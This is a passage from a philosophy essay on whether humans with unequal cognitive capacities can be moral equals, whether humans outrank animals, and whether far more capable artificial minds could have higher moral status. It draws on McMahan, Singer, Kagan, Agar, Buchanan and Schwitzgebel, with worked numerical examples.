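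Examples like those of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt also challenge the formula. Suppose a scientist has secretly fitted Ann with a device that will make her help a stranger if she is about to refuse. She helps of her own accord, and the device never operates. She seems to deserve credit, although she could not have scored 0. A defender of the formula might reply that her range depends on her ordinary abilities, not on a device that did nothing.

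A further difficulty is that people differ in their ability to make an effort. Pojman objected to Kant that some people find it much harder than others to do their duty. Spiegelberg can reply that moral energy is part of a person's equipment, so someone with a weak will has a smaller *r*. If depression reduces what Ann can achieve from 10 to 4, and she achieves 4, she still scores 1. But if every obstacle to trying harder reduces *r*, nobody falls short of it. To give anyone a score below 1, Spiegelberg has to suppose that some effort is up to people and not determined by their equipment, and that everyone has the same access to it. This resembles Kant's attempt to make rational agency independent of natural differences.

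Even if everyone can reach the same scores, this equality may not be important enough. Ratios of performance to capacity are easy to construct. A flea and an Olympic athlete can both jump 80 per cent as high as they are able to without being equals in any interesting sense. Golf handicaps give weak players a fair chance of winning, but nobody concludes that the players are equally good. The defender needs to show that moral value, unlike skill at golf, depends on the ratio, and that the ability to achieve it determines how people should treat one another.

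Ordinary judgement gives the first point some support. People often admire a shy child who speaks up for a bullied classmate more than a confident one who does the same. For the second, Kirby offers a tentative argument about two "moral twins", equally generous and brave throughout their lives. One has great ability, becomes a national leader and saves the country from crises. The other has less ability, stays in the village, raises a family and is good to friends. Their lives have the same moral value, but the leader's has far more effect on the world. Kirby suggests that this is a kind of injustice, because people who can perform equally well should, as far as possible, have an equal opportunity to make a difference.

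The villager may not have been wronged. The citizens whom the leader saved would have good reason to object if the state had given the villager an equal chance to run the country. Kirby's suggestion is more plausible as a case for better schools and wider opportunities than for equal influence. He mentions that it might also imply rewarding people in proportion to their moral performance. But that would give more to people who try harder, so it would provide equal terms for earning rewards rather than equal worth.

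Husi's demand that no similar but unequal property also matter raises a related problem. The ability to achieve *ethical* value seems to be such a property, and the story of the twins depends on that ability mattering. If a hospital can save either Ann or Ben, the fact that both can score anything from 0 to 1 does not explain why it should ignore the greater good that Ben could do. Kirby does not claim to have answered every such objection, only that the debate has moved from how unequal capacities could support any equality to whether this particular equality is morally basic.

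If the argument works, it includes every agent. The artificial mind with a score of 10,000 could achieve much more than Ben, but if it is an agent, its moral value also runs from 0 to 1, so its extra ability gives it no advantage on this measure. Someone who never has any agency is left out, because *r* is zero and the formula is undefined. Kirby uses "potential" to mean an ability that someone has, not the prospect of acquiring one, so a newborn baby qualifies only if the measure covers a whole life in which that ability develops. He assumes that other animals lack the necessary agency. But any degree of agency is enough, so if a chimpanzee that comforts an injured companion is exercising even a little, the formula gives it the same range as Ann.

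## Can humans be one another's equals and still rank above animals?

Most people who believe that all humans are equals also believe that a human matters more than a chimpanzee. Arneson's Singer Problem is to find a principle that bases both beliefs on cognitive capacities.

On the worked scale, it is easy to make humans near equals or to rank them well above animals, but harder to do both. If worth is proportional to capacity, Ann ranks well above the chimpanzee, but Ben ranks well above Ann. If worth levels off as capacity rises, Ann and Ben are close together, but the chimpanzee is not far behind. The step function gives the pattern most people want, but its defenders have to explain why status jumps at 50 and is flat everywhere else.

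### McMahan on the wrongness of killing

McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, distinguishes two problems. The *separation problem* is to find a morally important difference between all humans and all other animals. The *equality problem* is to explain how all those who rank higher can be equals. He thinks nobody can solve the separation problem, because any capacity that puts most humans above a line will leave some humans below it and may put some animals above it. He examines the equality problem by asking how wrong it is to kill someone.

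Many people accept what he calls the *equal wrongness thesis*, which applies to persons, meaning individuals who are self-conscious and at least minimally rational. On this thesis, the only facts about a person that affect how wrong it is to kill her are those that might make her liable to be killed or deserve it, such as her attacking someone else. Her age and intelligence make no difference. The thesis covers only the wrong of causing death, so a painful killing can still be worse than a painless one because the killer has also caused agony.

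In an earlier book, *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan had tried to fit this thesis into a two-tier account. Below a "threshold of respect", the wrongness of killing varies with the strength of the victim's interest in staying alive, and people may sacrifice one such being for the greater good. Above the threshold, all have the same inherent worth. By 2008 he thought that seven objections to this account were powerful. One is the variations objection, and these are some of the others:

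- Children develop gradually, so it is hard to believe that there is a moment when a child suddenly becomes everyone's equal.
- A threshold low enough to include very young children should also include chimpanzees. One high enough to exclude all animals also excludes young children and some adults.
- Breaking someone's leg is worse than breaking her toe because it harms her more. Death usually costs a 20-year-old much more than it costs a 90-year-old, yet the thesis treats this difference as irrelevant.
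- Suppose a runaway train will kill hundreds of people unless someone diverts it towards either a 20-year-old or a 90-year-old. Many people would divert it towards the 90-year-old. If the size of the loss matters in that choice, it is unclear why it should not matter when the killing is wrong.

The last two objections are a bigger problem for the equal wrongness thesis than for basic equality. Someone could hold that a year of life counts the same whoever loses it, and that killing the young is worse because they lose more years. That view makes some killings worse than others without ranking the victims. The objections about children and about where to put the line are harder to reconcile with basic equality, because they concern who counts as an equal.

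McMahan's repair is to add a middle tier. Below a lower threshold, people may trade one being's interests against another's. Above a higher threshold, everyone has the same maximum protection against being sacrificed. In between, protection grows with capacity. To illustrate, put the lower threshold at 20 and the higher one at 50, and let protection rise steadily between them:

*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 20)/30 for scores from 20 to 50

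| Being | Capacity score | Protection with two tiers | Protection with three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mouse | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A chimpanzee | 30 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A dolphin | 48 | 0 | 0.93 |
| A three-year-old child | 52 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 120 | 1 | 1 |

The extra scores are also invented. The interests of a being without special protection still count, but they can be outweighed when others would gain more from its death than it would lose.

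With three tiers, a child no longer jumps from one kind of status to another, and animals close to the line get nearly full protection. But McMahan sees a new problem. If the higher threshold has any force, it forbids sacrificing a person who scores 51 to save any number of beings who score 49, and a two-point difference seems far too slight to justify such a rule.

McMahan also considers dropping the upper threshold, so that protection keeps rising with capacity, and finds the result "profoundly counterintuitive". He thinks it would be less repellent to hold that killing is worse the more virtuous the victim is. His students all agreed that a rescuer should save a virtuous person before an unrepentant murderer who has served his sentence. But here, as in Steinhoff's lifeboat, people are ranked by their conduct or character, which does not help to place humans above chimpanzees. McMahan ends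 by calling it virtually unthinkable to give up equality, though he suspects that equality rests on "distressingly insecure foundations".

### Whether a small difference can carry a large one

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) turns McMahan's worry about 51 and 49 into a general argument. It can be set out as follows:

1. Nobody has a principled reason for putting the threshold for personhood at exactly one level of capacity and not slightly higher or lower.
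2. So a being just above the threshold should have at most a moderately higher status than a being just below it. Any large difference in status has to come from their distance from the line.
3. A three-year-old child is just above the threshold, and a dolphin is just below it. So the child's status is at most moderately higher than the dolphin's.
4. If all persons are equals, an adult has the same status as the child.
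5. So an adult's status is at most moderately higher than the dolphin's.

Anyone who rejects the fourth step in order to rank adults far above dolphins must also rank adults above three-year-olds. The paper concludes that there is no principled way to hold that persons are equal to one another and superior to animals, and it recommends giving up the claim of superiority. A modest medical benefit or an evening's entertainment could then not justify harming apes or dolphins, and protecting their habitat could outweigh important human interests in farming or tourism.

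Carter, Christiano and Allen Buchanan keep the step in moral status and reply, as Rawls did, that its edge is merely vague. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* answers that the vague region has edges too, so the same problem arises there. This is not conclusive, because those edges may also be vague. But vagueness fits a gradual rise in status better than a step. If there is no fact about whether a being who scores 48 is a person, it is odd to insist that it has either a person's full status or none of it. It seems more natural to place it in McMahan's middle tier.

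Arneson considers making the line very thick. If everyone below 40 is clearly not a person and everyone above 60 clearly is, the difference between the two groups is large enough to matter. But Ann and Ben are 40 points apart, twice the width of that line. Arneson asks what mistake someone would make by saying that the gap between the least reflective people and the most perceptive saints matters just as much, and thickening the line does not answer that question.

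The argument about dolphins is also narrower than its conclusion suggests, because it applies only to animals near the threshold. In the three-tier example, Ann and Ben are equals, no tiny difference in capacity has a huge effect, and both rank far above the mouse and three times as high as the chimpanzee. Only the dolphin comes close. A believer in human superiority could therefore keep most of it by accepting a slope, provided that most animals are well below the threshold. That depends on what animals can do and on how much a young child must be able to do to count as a person. The slope also does not answer the variations objection, because its defenders still have to explain why protection stops rising at 50.

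### Giving equal interests equal weight

Singer solves the problem by giving up the claim that humans rank higher. His principle of equal consideration of interests gives the same weight to any two interests of the same kind and strength, whoever has them. If either a child or a rat must suffer a toothache, and the rat's would be slightly worse, then on this principle the rat should be spared. Humans will still come first in many conflicts because they have interests that rats lack, such as a child's interest in learning arithmetic.

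Sher replies that equality needs a factual ground even if, as Singer holds, it is a prescription. Singer can offer consciousness as that ground, since only beings with conscious experiences can have interests. Consciousness also comes in degrees, but this matters less for him than for Rawls or McMahan. If an injury hurts a rat half as much as it hurts a woman, the rat has a smaller interest in avoiding it, and Singer's principle already takes that into account. It makes no second reduction for the rat's lesser sophistication. Those who rank humans above animals do make this second reduction, so under the variations objection they must explain why they don't also make it among humans.

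Utilitarianism offers a weaker kind of human equality, since a genius's richer interests can still outweigh other people's. Arneson once regarded this as a flaw in the theory. He now thinks it is an advantage if nobody can make the stronger ideals of equality coherent.

The principle also conflicts with common judgements about animals. Kagan thinks it more important to relieve a human's toothache than an equally painful toothache in a mouse. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees but gives a different reason. People with toothache cannot work, study or enjoy their friends' company, so the human has more at stake. To remove this difference, Lloyd imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe. The pains are equally bad, pass quickly and leave no memory, and the human was not doing anything in particular. Lloyd judges that neither pain matters more. Kagan at first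 agreed, but later was inclined to think the human's pain matters more, though less confidently than about the toothache.

Lloyd's example weakens the case for weighting human pain more heavily, but many people think animals differ from humans in their *rights*. They would forbid a surgeon to kill one healthy human for organs that would save five others, but would allow a vet to do this with rabbits. Someone who gives humans and rabbits the same status has to allow both or forbid both. Lloyd grants that equal status is more counterintuitive for rights than for pain. He still prefers it to theories that rank humans higher, because those theories must either give some severely disabled humans a much lower status or rely on facts that have little to do with what those humans are like.

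### Degrees in principle, tiers in practice

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, Kagan concludes that people count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish. He adds that this ranking does not justify the way people now treat animals, which he calls a "moral horror".

The same reasoning implies that Ben counts for more than Ann, which Kagan calls the problem of normal variation. The first of his two answers is that differences among ordinary adults are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so people can disregard them. This answer largely satisfies him, but it depends on how much capacities vary. On the scale in this example, the gap between Ann and Ben is too large to disregard.

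His other answer is *practical realism*, the view that moral rules should suit the limited knowledge and motivation of the agents who have to follow them. People could not reliably use a scale with hundreds of levels of status. They could probably manage about half a dozen, and Kagan sketches what these might be:

- persons
- great apes, whales, dolphins and squid
- dogs, pigs and parrots
- rabbits, cows and squirrels
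- fish, reptiles and most birds
- insects and spiders

With so few levels, all ordinary adult humans would share one, and Ann and Ben would be equals. People would usually assign a level by species but make exceptions in obvious cases. A golden retriever that discussed its holiday plans and wrote poetry would count as a person. Some humans with very severe cognitive impairments might have a lower status than other humans, although Kagan thinks the fact that they could have been persons raises it somewhat.

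Lloyd doubts that this fact can matter so much. He compares a child whose parents lost a fortune just before she was born with one whose family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but that does not give her a stronger claim to help.

Kagan's view explains why people should treat Ann and Ben alike, but it makes their equality depend partly on human ignorance. In Lipshitz's Knowersville, where a cheap chip measures everyone's capacities perfectly, part of the case for a single human level would disappear. Kagan could answer that the rules must suit people's motives as well as their knowledge, and that people would still be bad at living by a ranking. But Arneson doubts that ignorance or convenience is the real reason for believing in equality. He says nobody disputes that he is less intelligent than some other people, but he still thinks his right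 to live as he chooses should count for as much as theirs. McMahan finds the idea that equality is only a useful policy almost as hard to accept as giving up equality.

### Belonging to the human species

Basing worth on species membership would place every human above every animal and leave no differences of degree among humans. The philosopher Rahul Kumar argues that principles of equality are based on the life characteristic of a human being, which includes governing oneself by reason. McMahan considers a version on which every human has an inner tendency to develop towards such a life, even if illness or injury blocks it. He replies that some humans may lack the genes for this development, which makes it hard to say in what sense they are "directed" towards rationality and a chimpanzee is not. The tendency also comes in degrees, since some individuals need only food and shelter to become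 rational while others would need additional help, in varying amounts.

Robert Nozick suggested instead that members of any species may favour their own kind, as people favour their families. Arneson points out that this permits humans to put humans first but does not require them to. If it were a requirement, a Martian who wanted to save ten ordinary humans would have to save one Martian with dementia instead. Killmister's comparison with relatives also suggests that favouring humans does not imply that they rank higher.

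### What people judge when capacities are equal

Psychologists have tested whether people put humans over animals because of humans' capacities or simply because they are human. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) reported six studies with a total of 2,217 participants, recruited online in the United States.

In the first study, 250 people read about cognitively impaired humans and trained chimpanzees, some with lower and some with higher mental capacities. The researchers told them that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had the same capacities, and that all could suffer equally. They excluded anyone who still rated the chimpanzees' capacities lower. Participants then decided who should get a medicine that could save only one life. In the second study, 253 people answered similar questions, but the range of capacities extended to the ordinary human level and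 beyond.

| Who needs the medicine | Favoured the first | Either equally right | Favoured the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or chimpanzee, both at the higher level (first study) | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Less capable human or more capable chimpanzee (first study) | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Human or chimpanzee with equal capacities (second study) | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Less capable human or more capable chimpanzee (second study) | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
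| More or less capable human (second study) | 51.4% | 47.4% | 1.2% |
| More or less capable chimpanzee (second study) | 61.7% | 37.1% | 1.2% |

Support for the human fell as the chimpanzee became more capable, but most participants favoured the human even when the two were equally capable. A third study, with 559 people, used invented extraterrestrials called Atlans to test whether what matters is the capacity *typical* of a species. About 55 per cent favoured humans over Atlans when typical Atlans were as advanced as humans, and about 60 per cent did when typical Atlans were no more advanced than monkeys. The difference was not statistically significant.

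Later studies varied the rescuer's species. When a human and an Atlan had equally advanced minds, 55.8 per cent of participants said that a human rescuer should save the human, while 40.1 per cent said that an Atlan rescuer should save the Atlan. The preference for humans therefore seems to be partly the partiality Nozick described and partly a belief that humans matter more, whoever is choosing. But when a human rescuer had to choose between equally advanced members of two alien species, 95.2 per cent said to flip a coin, which treats the two as equals.

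These results cannot show whether humans matter more than chimpanzees, since a majority can be wrong. They come from one country and from imaginary choices, some very strange. Whom people would save first is also an imperfect measure of moral status, since they can favour their own kind without ranking it higher. But the results weaken one argument for basing human superiority on reason. Some philosophers treat it as obvious that humans come first and offer rationality as the best explanation. If most people would put humans first even without a difference in rationality, their belief that humans come first is poor evidence that rationality is the reason.

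The results also raise doubts about how firmly people believe in equality among humans. About half of the second study's participants favoured the more capable of two humans. That figure averages three comparisons, two of which involved a human with the mental capacities of an animal, so it does not show what people would say about Ann and Ben. In the first study, where both humans had impairments, 67.2 per cent said saving either was equally right.

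Caviola, Wilks and colleagues report in *Becoming speciesist* that children give humans less priority over animals than adults do. This suggests that people partly learn to put humans first, but they could be learning either a prejudice or a moral truth.

### What would settle the matter

Better knowledge of animals would show how many are close to any proposed threshold. If great apes and dolphins turned out to be much less capable than young children, the 2025 argument would affect fewer animals. But no discovery about apes could explain why capacity should affect status only below the threshold. To explain that, a defender of both beliefs needs to show why some capacity matters, with a reason that applies equally to Ann and Ben but not to the chimpanzee.

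Such reasons are easier to find for some rights than for others. A being that cannot understand an operation cannot consent to it, and one that cannot follow public rules cannot complain that they are unfair to it. So rights to consent and to fair terms belong to persons, and Ann can have them as fully as Ben. In that sense, humans can be equals and still have a status that most or all animals lack. It does not follow that a human's pain matters more than the same pain in an animal, or that we should rescue a human first.

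Lloyd's example can be extended to test any argument for that stronger claim. Suppose Ann, Ben and a chimpanzee each stub a toe and feel the same pain. An argument that human pain counts for more has to favour Ann over the chimpanzee without also favouring Ben over Ann. None of the capacity-based arguments so far does this without stipulating where differences in capacity stop counting.

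## Could a far more capable mind have a higher moral status than a human?

A *super-patient* is a being with higher moral status than a human. Nobody has found one, but the artificial mind in the worked example, with its score of 10,000, is an obvious candidate. Whether it ranks above Ann and Ben, like whether Ben ranks above Ann, seems to depend on whether differences in capacity still affect status among persons.

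In this example, Ann scores 40 points lower than Ben on a measure of capacity and 9,920 points lower than an artificial mind. If differences in score affect moral status, the artificial mind ranks above both humans, but Ben also ranks above Ann. If they do not, all three have the same status. The three simplest ways of linking worth to capacity show this pattern.

| How worth depends on capacity | Ben's worth as a multiple of Ann's | The artificial mind's worth as a multiple of Ben's |
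|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1.5 | 83.3 |
| A single step at 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Levelling off | 1.016 | 1.0025 |

When worth levels off, the gap in worth between the artificial mind and Ben is smaller than the gap between Ben and Ann. None of the three theories makes Ann and Ben exact equals and also ranks the artificial mind above them, so anyone who thinks that humans are equals and that something could outrank them needs a different theory.

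### A range with an upper limit

Waldron's common range of capacities could have an upper limit as well as a lower one, just as Ohio has both a northern and a southern border. If the range for human equality ran from 50 to 200, Ann and Ben would be inside it and the artificial mind would be above it. Arneson's preferred account includes such an upper limit and gives creatures above it more status than persons.

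However, an upper limit on the range does not by itself create a higher rank. Toronto is outside Ohio, but that does not make it rank higher than Columbus. A mind above the range would not be equal to humans in the respect the range concerns, but showing that it mattered more would take a further argument.

The limit also needs a reason, and Waldron's religious story might supply one. A being that could never do wrong would have nothing to repent, so it could not share the human story of sin and forgiveness. But being very clever is different from being unable to do wrong, and a mind that scored 10,000 might still lie or break its promises.

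### A second threshold

Allen Buchanan asked in 2009 whether genetic or cybernetic enhancement could give humans a higher moral status. Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, sets out Buchanan's answer and disputes it. Buchanan accepts that enhancement could raise a being's status to that of a person. A sheep with a human's mental powers, for example, would be a person. But he assumes that all persons have the same status, which depends on whether they can reason about what to do and take part in holding others to account, not on how well they do it. Improving these abilities further would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

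Buchanan also has a reason for caution, which Gray (2020) explains in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*. If people treated every relevant capacity as a matter of degree, they might be tempted to raise or lower the status of existing humans, and history shows how badly that could go. This reason relies on the link between the two questions.

Agar tries to break the link with a distinction he takes from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. No improvement in capacity affects status beyond a *strong threshold*, whereas much larger improvements, though not moderate ones, could affect it beyond a *weak threshold*. If "moderate" covers the whole human range above the minimum, Ann and Ben are equals and a super-patient is still possible. Agar compares this to a language school with introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, but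 only a large difference moves someone into another class.

The school can justify its divisions by convenience, but convenience does not explain a basic moral status. Suppose engineers improved Ben in steps of 40 points, the gap between him and Ann, until he reached 10,000 after 247 steps. For the final mind to have a higher status than Ben has now, at least one step must raise his status. Agar has to explain why that step matters when the same gap between Ann and Ben does not.

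To support weak thresholds, Gray cites Husi, who finds it implausible that losing some of a capacity could greatly lower someone's status while gaining the same amount would not raise it at all. But the same asymmetry holds for Ann and Ben. If its implausibility is a good reason to think that a mind at 10,000 outranks Ben, it is also a reason to think that Ben outranks Ann, as Husi concludes.

A better explanation might come from Buchanan's worry that enhanced people could develop forms of cooperation too demanding for everyone else. He compares them to bridge players who cannot include people who know only Go Fish. On Andersson's account of fair terms, the minimum is whatever cooperation requires. If a society of very capable minds ran on rules that demanded a score of 1,000, it would exclude Ann and Ben for the same reason and would not rank one above the other. They would lose a claim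 to a say in that society but keep their status in morality as a whole, just as someone who cannot play bridge matters no less than someone who can. Buchanan sees the problem as a conflict of interests between beings of equal status.

### Agar's argument from stones, animals and persons

Buchanan thinks that anyone who believes in a higher moral status should be able to say what would confer it. People can easily imagine beings who calculate or read much faster than humans, but it is hard to see why that would make them matter more. He grants that philosophers should not "confuse a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence", but he finds the idea unconvincing without a description of the threshold for higher status.

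Agar replies that if a cognitive capacity confers the higher status, humans should expect to be unable to describe it. Anyone who understood how *post-persons*, his name for super-patients, reason about what to do could do some of that reasoning, however haltingly, and would therefore be a post-person. He compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal arithmetic. To understand the proof, a person must be able to work through its key steps, and having heard the conclusion is not enough.

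This explains why nobody can describe a higher status, but it does not show that there is one. Agar offers an inductive argument for that:

1. Stones have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more.
2. Practical reasoning has no upper limit. Someone could in principle know everything about English, because a finite community of speakers determines what there is to know, but reasoning, like mathematics, can always improve.
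3. Three levels of status already fall within the small range of minds that people know. So the vast range above it probably contains at least one more.

He adds that more capable beings would judge the question better than humans. If those beings are sincere, he argues, humans should defer to them, just as students accept from better mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1 even if it still seems absurd.

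The induction has less support than its three levels suggest. Singer and Ebert deny that persons rank above other conscious beings, so for them there is only one step. Even if both steps are real, each involves a new kind of capacity. The first is experience, which stones lack, and the second, according to Buchanan, is the ability to hold one another to account, which animals lack. If the pattern continued, the next step would need another new capacity, not just better reasoning, which already distinguishes Ben from Ann.

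Agar thinks his inference is stronger than the inference from life on Earth to intelligent life elsewhere, because it starts from three cases rather than one. But astronomers have good evidence that the same physics and chemistry apply on other planets, while nobody has a comparable theory of what produces levels of moral status.

We also can't yet settle the question by deferring to a far more capable mind, because no such mind has given its judgment. If one did claim a higher status, humans would have some reason to be wary, since slaveholders also thought that they reasoned better than the people they ranked below them.

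### A capacity of a wholly new kind

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) relies on a new capacity. He imagines *supra-persons*, whose psychological capacities are further above those of humans than human capacities are above those of the highest animals. Ben scores 120, which is 90 points above the chimpanzee, so a being would have to score more than 210 to be further above Ben than he is above the chimpanzee.

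McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about merely enhancing the capacities humans already have. But he thinks that self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons emerged when several capacities found in animals grew together, and that further growth might produce something equally new. He gives two examples:

- Supra-persons might have *libertarian free will*, a power to choose that is incompatible with determinism. Many people believe that free will raises humans above animals. If they are right about its importance but wrong to think humans have it, supra-persons who had it would outrank humans.
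- Supra-persons might experience other individuals' mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. This could be better for moral agency than ordinary empathy.

A capacity like this could make a being a super-patient without making humans unequal to one another, because Ann and Ben would both lack it. But it would not explain why their unequal powers of ordinary reasoning don't matter, so human equality would still need its own defence. And if supra-persons had the new capacity to different degrees, the variations objection would apply to them.

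It is also unclear why either capacity should bring more protection. Free will might make supra-persons more fully responsible for their actions, and so more deserving of praise and blame, but that does not show their pain matters more. Sharing other people's feelings might make them better at caring for others, yet few people think a nurse's life is worth more than a patient's.

McMahan concedes that these speculations "prove nothing". He also objects to the alternative, on which there is exactly one threshold, with every animal below it and every human after birth above it, alongside any greater being that might ever exist. He finds this "too congenial to be true". His suspicion is fair when someone places the only threshold just below humans and cannot say why, although a belief people have a selfish reason to hold may still be correct.

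The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel applies a similar distinction to artificial minds. His *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026) describes a *quantitative* route to higher status, in which a mind has much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality, or the ability to flourish in friendship and creative work. He thinks equality among humans is an obstacle to this route, because people do not normally give extra moral weight to someone who has stronger joys and sorrows or reasons better. A mind might overcome this obstacle if it had so much more of the capacity that the difference became one of kind. Or it might have the same formal status as humans but so much more at stake that its interests usually took priority.

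On the *qualitative* route, a mind has higher moral status because it has some property that humans lack and cannot conceive of. Whether this is possible depends on how many things can ground moral status. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can deny that an unknown property would count, but someone who accepts several grounds has no clear reason to think that humans have them all. This route has a better chance of avoiding the conclusion that humans are unequal, because no human has the property, but nobody can say what evidence would show that a mind had it.

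Schwitzgebel (2023) asks in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* whether humans have already crossed the final threshold of moral status, so that a more capable mind would only be their peer, or whether they ought to yield to superior minds. He leaves the question open. Humans seem to surpass other animals in emotional range, reasoning and worthwhile activities, so nobody has had to decide which of these matters most. Artificial minds might have them in very different proportions. One machine might reason far better than any human but feel nothing good or bad, while another might feel enormous pleasure but have no higher thought. Depending on the theory, each could be superior to humans, equal to them or not a person at all.

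A single score of 10,000 does not show these differences or whether the mind is conscious. Schwitzgebel assumes that a machine with no conscious experience would fall far short of being a person, however capable it was.

### Whether any property can raise status

David Wendler argued in 2023 that no property enhances moral status. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI*, treats this as a significant challenge to frameworks that give artificial minds graduated protection. If Wendler is right, a being either has moral status or lacks it, so nothing could be a super-patient. But Ann would not outrank the chimpanzee either, as long as the chimpanzee has moral status. Humans could therefore be sure that nothing ranked above them only if they gave up their own rank above animals.

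Mikeda avoids the dispute by linking each obligation to a specific capacity. A greater capacity to suffer creates stronger obligations to prevent suffering, and more sophisticated autonomy creates stronger obligations to respect preferences. DeGrazia's *Interests Model* is similar to Singer's principle. Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* that on this model all sentient beings have the same status, but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests.

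Some cases that seem to involve higher status can instead be explained by differences in how much each individual has to lose. McMahan's supra-persons would live longer than humans and have a greater capacity for well-being, so they would usually lose more by dying. That alone could explain why a rescuer should save them first. To show that they had higher status, McMahan would need a case in which a supra-person and a human had the same amount to lose.

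Gray reaches the opposite conclusion from Agar and McMahan. He expects technology to give enhanced beings direct control over their mental states and to dampen their pain. Since he thinks status depends on vulnerability, he concludes that they would rank below ordinary humans. But his view still makes status depend on a trait that varies among ordinary humans. If Ann is easier to hurt than Ben, she should apparently outrank him, and someone who became less vulnerable through years of meditation should lose status. Most people would say that such a person matters just as much as before but needs less protection from distress.

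### What humans could lose

A super-patient could have stronger protection than a human only if human protection is not already total. Buchanan describes persons as inviolable, which seems to leave no room for stronger protection. McMahan replies that few people believe in absolute prohibitions, since most would allow killing one innocent person if that were the only way to stop others from killing a very large number. He also thinks such prohibitions are arbitrary. If torture were absolutely wrong, nobody could use even the mildest form of it to prevent a catastrophe, but they might be allowed to do something only slightly less bad that didn't count as torture.

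McMahan thinks that everyone is violable to some degree. For illustration, he supposes that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves about 1,000 others. He finds it plausible that saving fewer supra-persons, perhaps 950 or 900, would justify killing a human. Killing a supra-person might require saving 1,100 humans, or even 2,000.

These numbers imply only a modest difference in status. If we extend his example to require that a killing save at least 1,000 times as much worth as it destroys, the three functions give very different results.

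| How worth depends on capacity | Artificial minds whose rescue would justify killing Ben | People like Ben whose rescue would justify killing the artificial mind |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 12 | 83,334 |
| A single step at 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Levelling off | 998 | 1,003 |

In this example, nothing about Ben changes when artificial minds come into existence. He has as much worth as before, and other humans have no more right to kill him than they had. But on two of the three functions, there are now beings whose lives could outweigh his more easily.

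Agar fears a more radical loss. Emergencies in which someone must kill to prevent a disaster are rare, but people often harm animals simply to gain a benefit, as when they eat meat or test medicines. He calls the most important cases of this kind *supreme opportunities*. At present nobody may kill a person for medical research, however useful the results. One explanation Agar considers is that persons are capable of practical reason, which they would keep if super-patients existed. The other is that nobody else involved has a higher status. If the second is correct, creating super-patients would take this protection away, and people might become suitable subjects for research on super-patients' diseases.

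Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits the lower levels of moral status. People feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys for the benefit of humans, so higher status seems to permit using beings of lower status. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* draws a similar parallel. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from one human towards five sheep, and super-patients might think themselves entitled to let many humans die to save one of their own.

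Common judgements about animals also count against Agar's explanation. When a vet kills one rabbit to save five others with its organs, no one whose life is at stake has a higher status than the victim, yet many people would allow the operation. People who forbid the same operation on a human seem to be responding to something about humans, not to the absence of anyone higher. Agar could say that rabbits lack protection because humans exist somewhere, even if those humans have nothing at stake. But then Ann could lose her protection because a super-patient came into existence in a distant galaxy, which is hard to believe.

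If humans' protection depends instead on what humans are like, super-patients might have stronger claims in emergencies without gaining a right to use humans for their benefit. Agar reports a similar suggestion from Douglas, that a small difference in status would matter only in supreme emergencies. Agar replies that the gaps in status between stones, animals and persons are large, so the gap between persons and super-patients would probably be large too.

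### Whether it would be wrong to create super-patients

Agar concludes that people should not create super-patients. He assumes that super-patients would never abuse their power, and that any sacrifices they demanded would be morally justified. Humans could not complain about those demands, but they could complain about the earlier decision to create beings who were entitled to make them. Nobody has a duty to create such beings, and if nobody creates them, their needs never arise.

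He doubts that humans would receive enough in return. Experiments on rhesus monkeys may help produce a treatment for Parkinson's disease, but if it were expensive, doctors would give it to monkeys only after all the human patients had received it. He expects super-patients to treat humans much the same way.

Douglas had argued in an earlier paper that Buchanan's doubts about higher status do not answer such worries. He accepts that super-patients are possible and that humans might become less immune to permissible harm, but denies that this would make it wrong to create super-patients. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) calls this loss of immunity a *meta-harm* because it makes someone liable to further harm. He then makes two main objections to Agar.

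The first concerns compensation. People mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that super-patients would always treat humans as morality requires, so the right comparison is a world in which humans always treated monkeys as they should. Monkeys in that world might be no worse off than if humans had never existed, depending on how much compensation morality requires for the harms it permits.

The second objection is that even uncompensated harms could be outweighed. Douglas imagines an observer who could create persons in a world that has animals but no persons. This would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. He thinks it far from clear that the observer should refrain. Super-patients might likewise have lives good enough to justify creating them, and existing humans who became super-patients would gain protection themselves.

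The example shows that a loss to beings of lower status does not automatically make it wrong to create higher ones. But those judging it are persons, who owe their existence to such a change, so their verdict may be no more impartial than the view McMahan found too congenial. Nobody in the example could refuse the change, whereas humans can object to becoming more liable to sacrifice. Douglas would have to explain when the value of new lives could override their objection.

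Ingmar Persson accuses Agar of bias towards humans. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, Persson thinks it would be good, other things being equal, to create super-patients, and that nobody could object to sacrifices that morality permitted super-patients to demand. Agar answers that justice gives priority to the worst off, who would probably be the ordinary humans. This answer is hard to reconcile with his prediction, because if justice still gave humans priority after super-patients existed, super-patients could not put all their own needs first. Agar has to explain why the priority applies to the decision to create super-patients but is so much weaker once they exist.

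### Choosing without knowing who ranks higher

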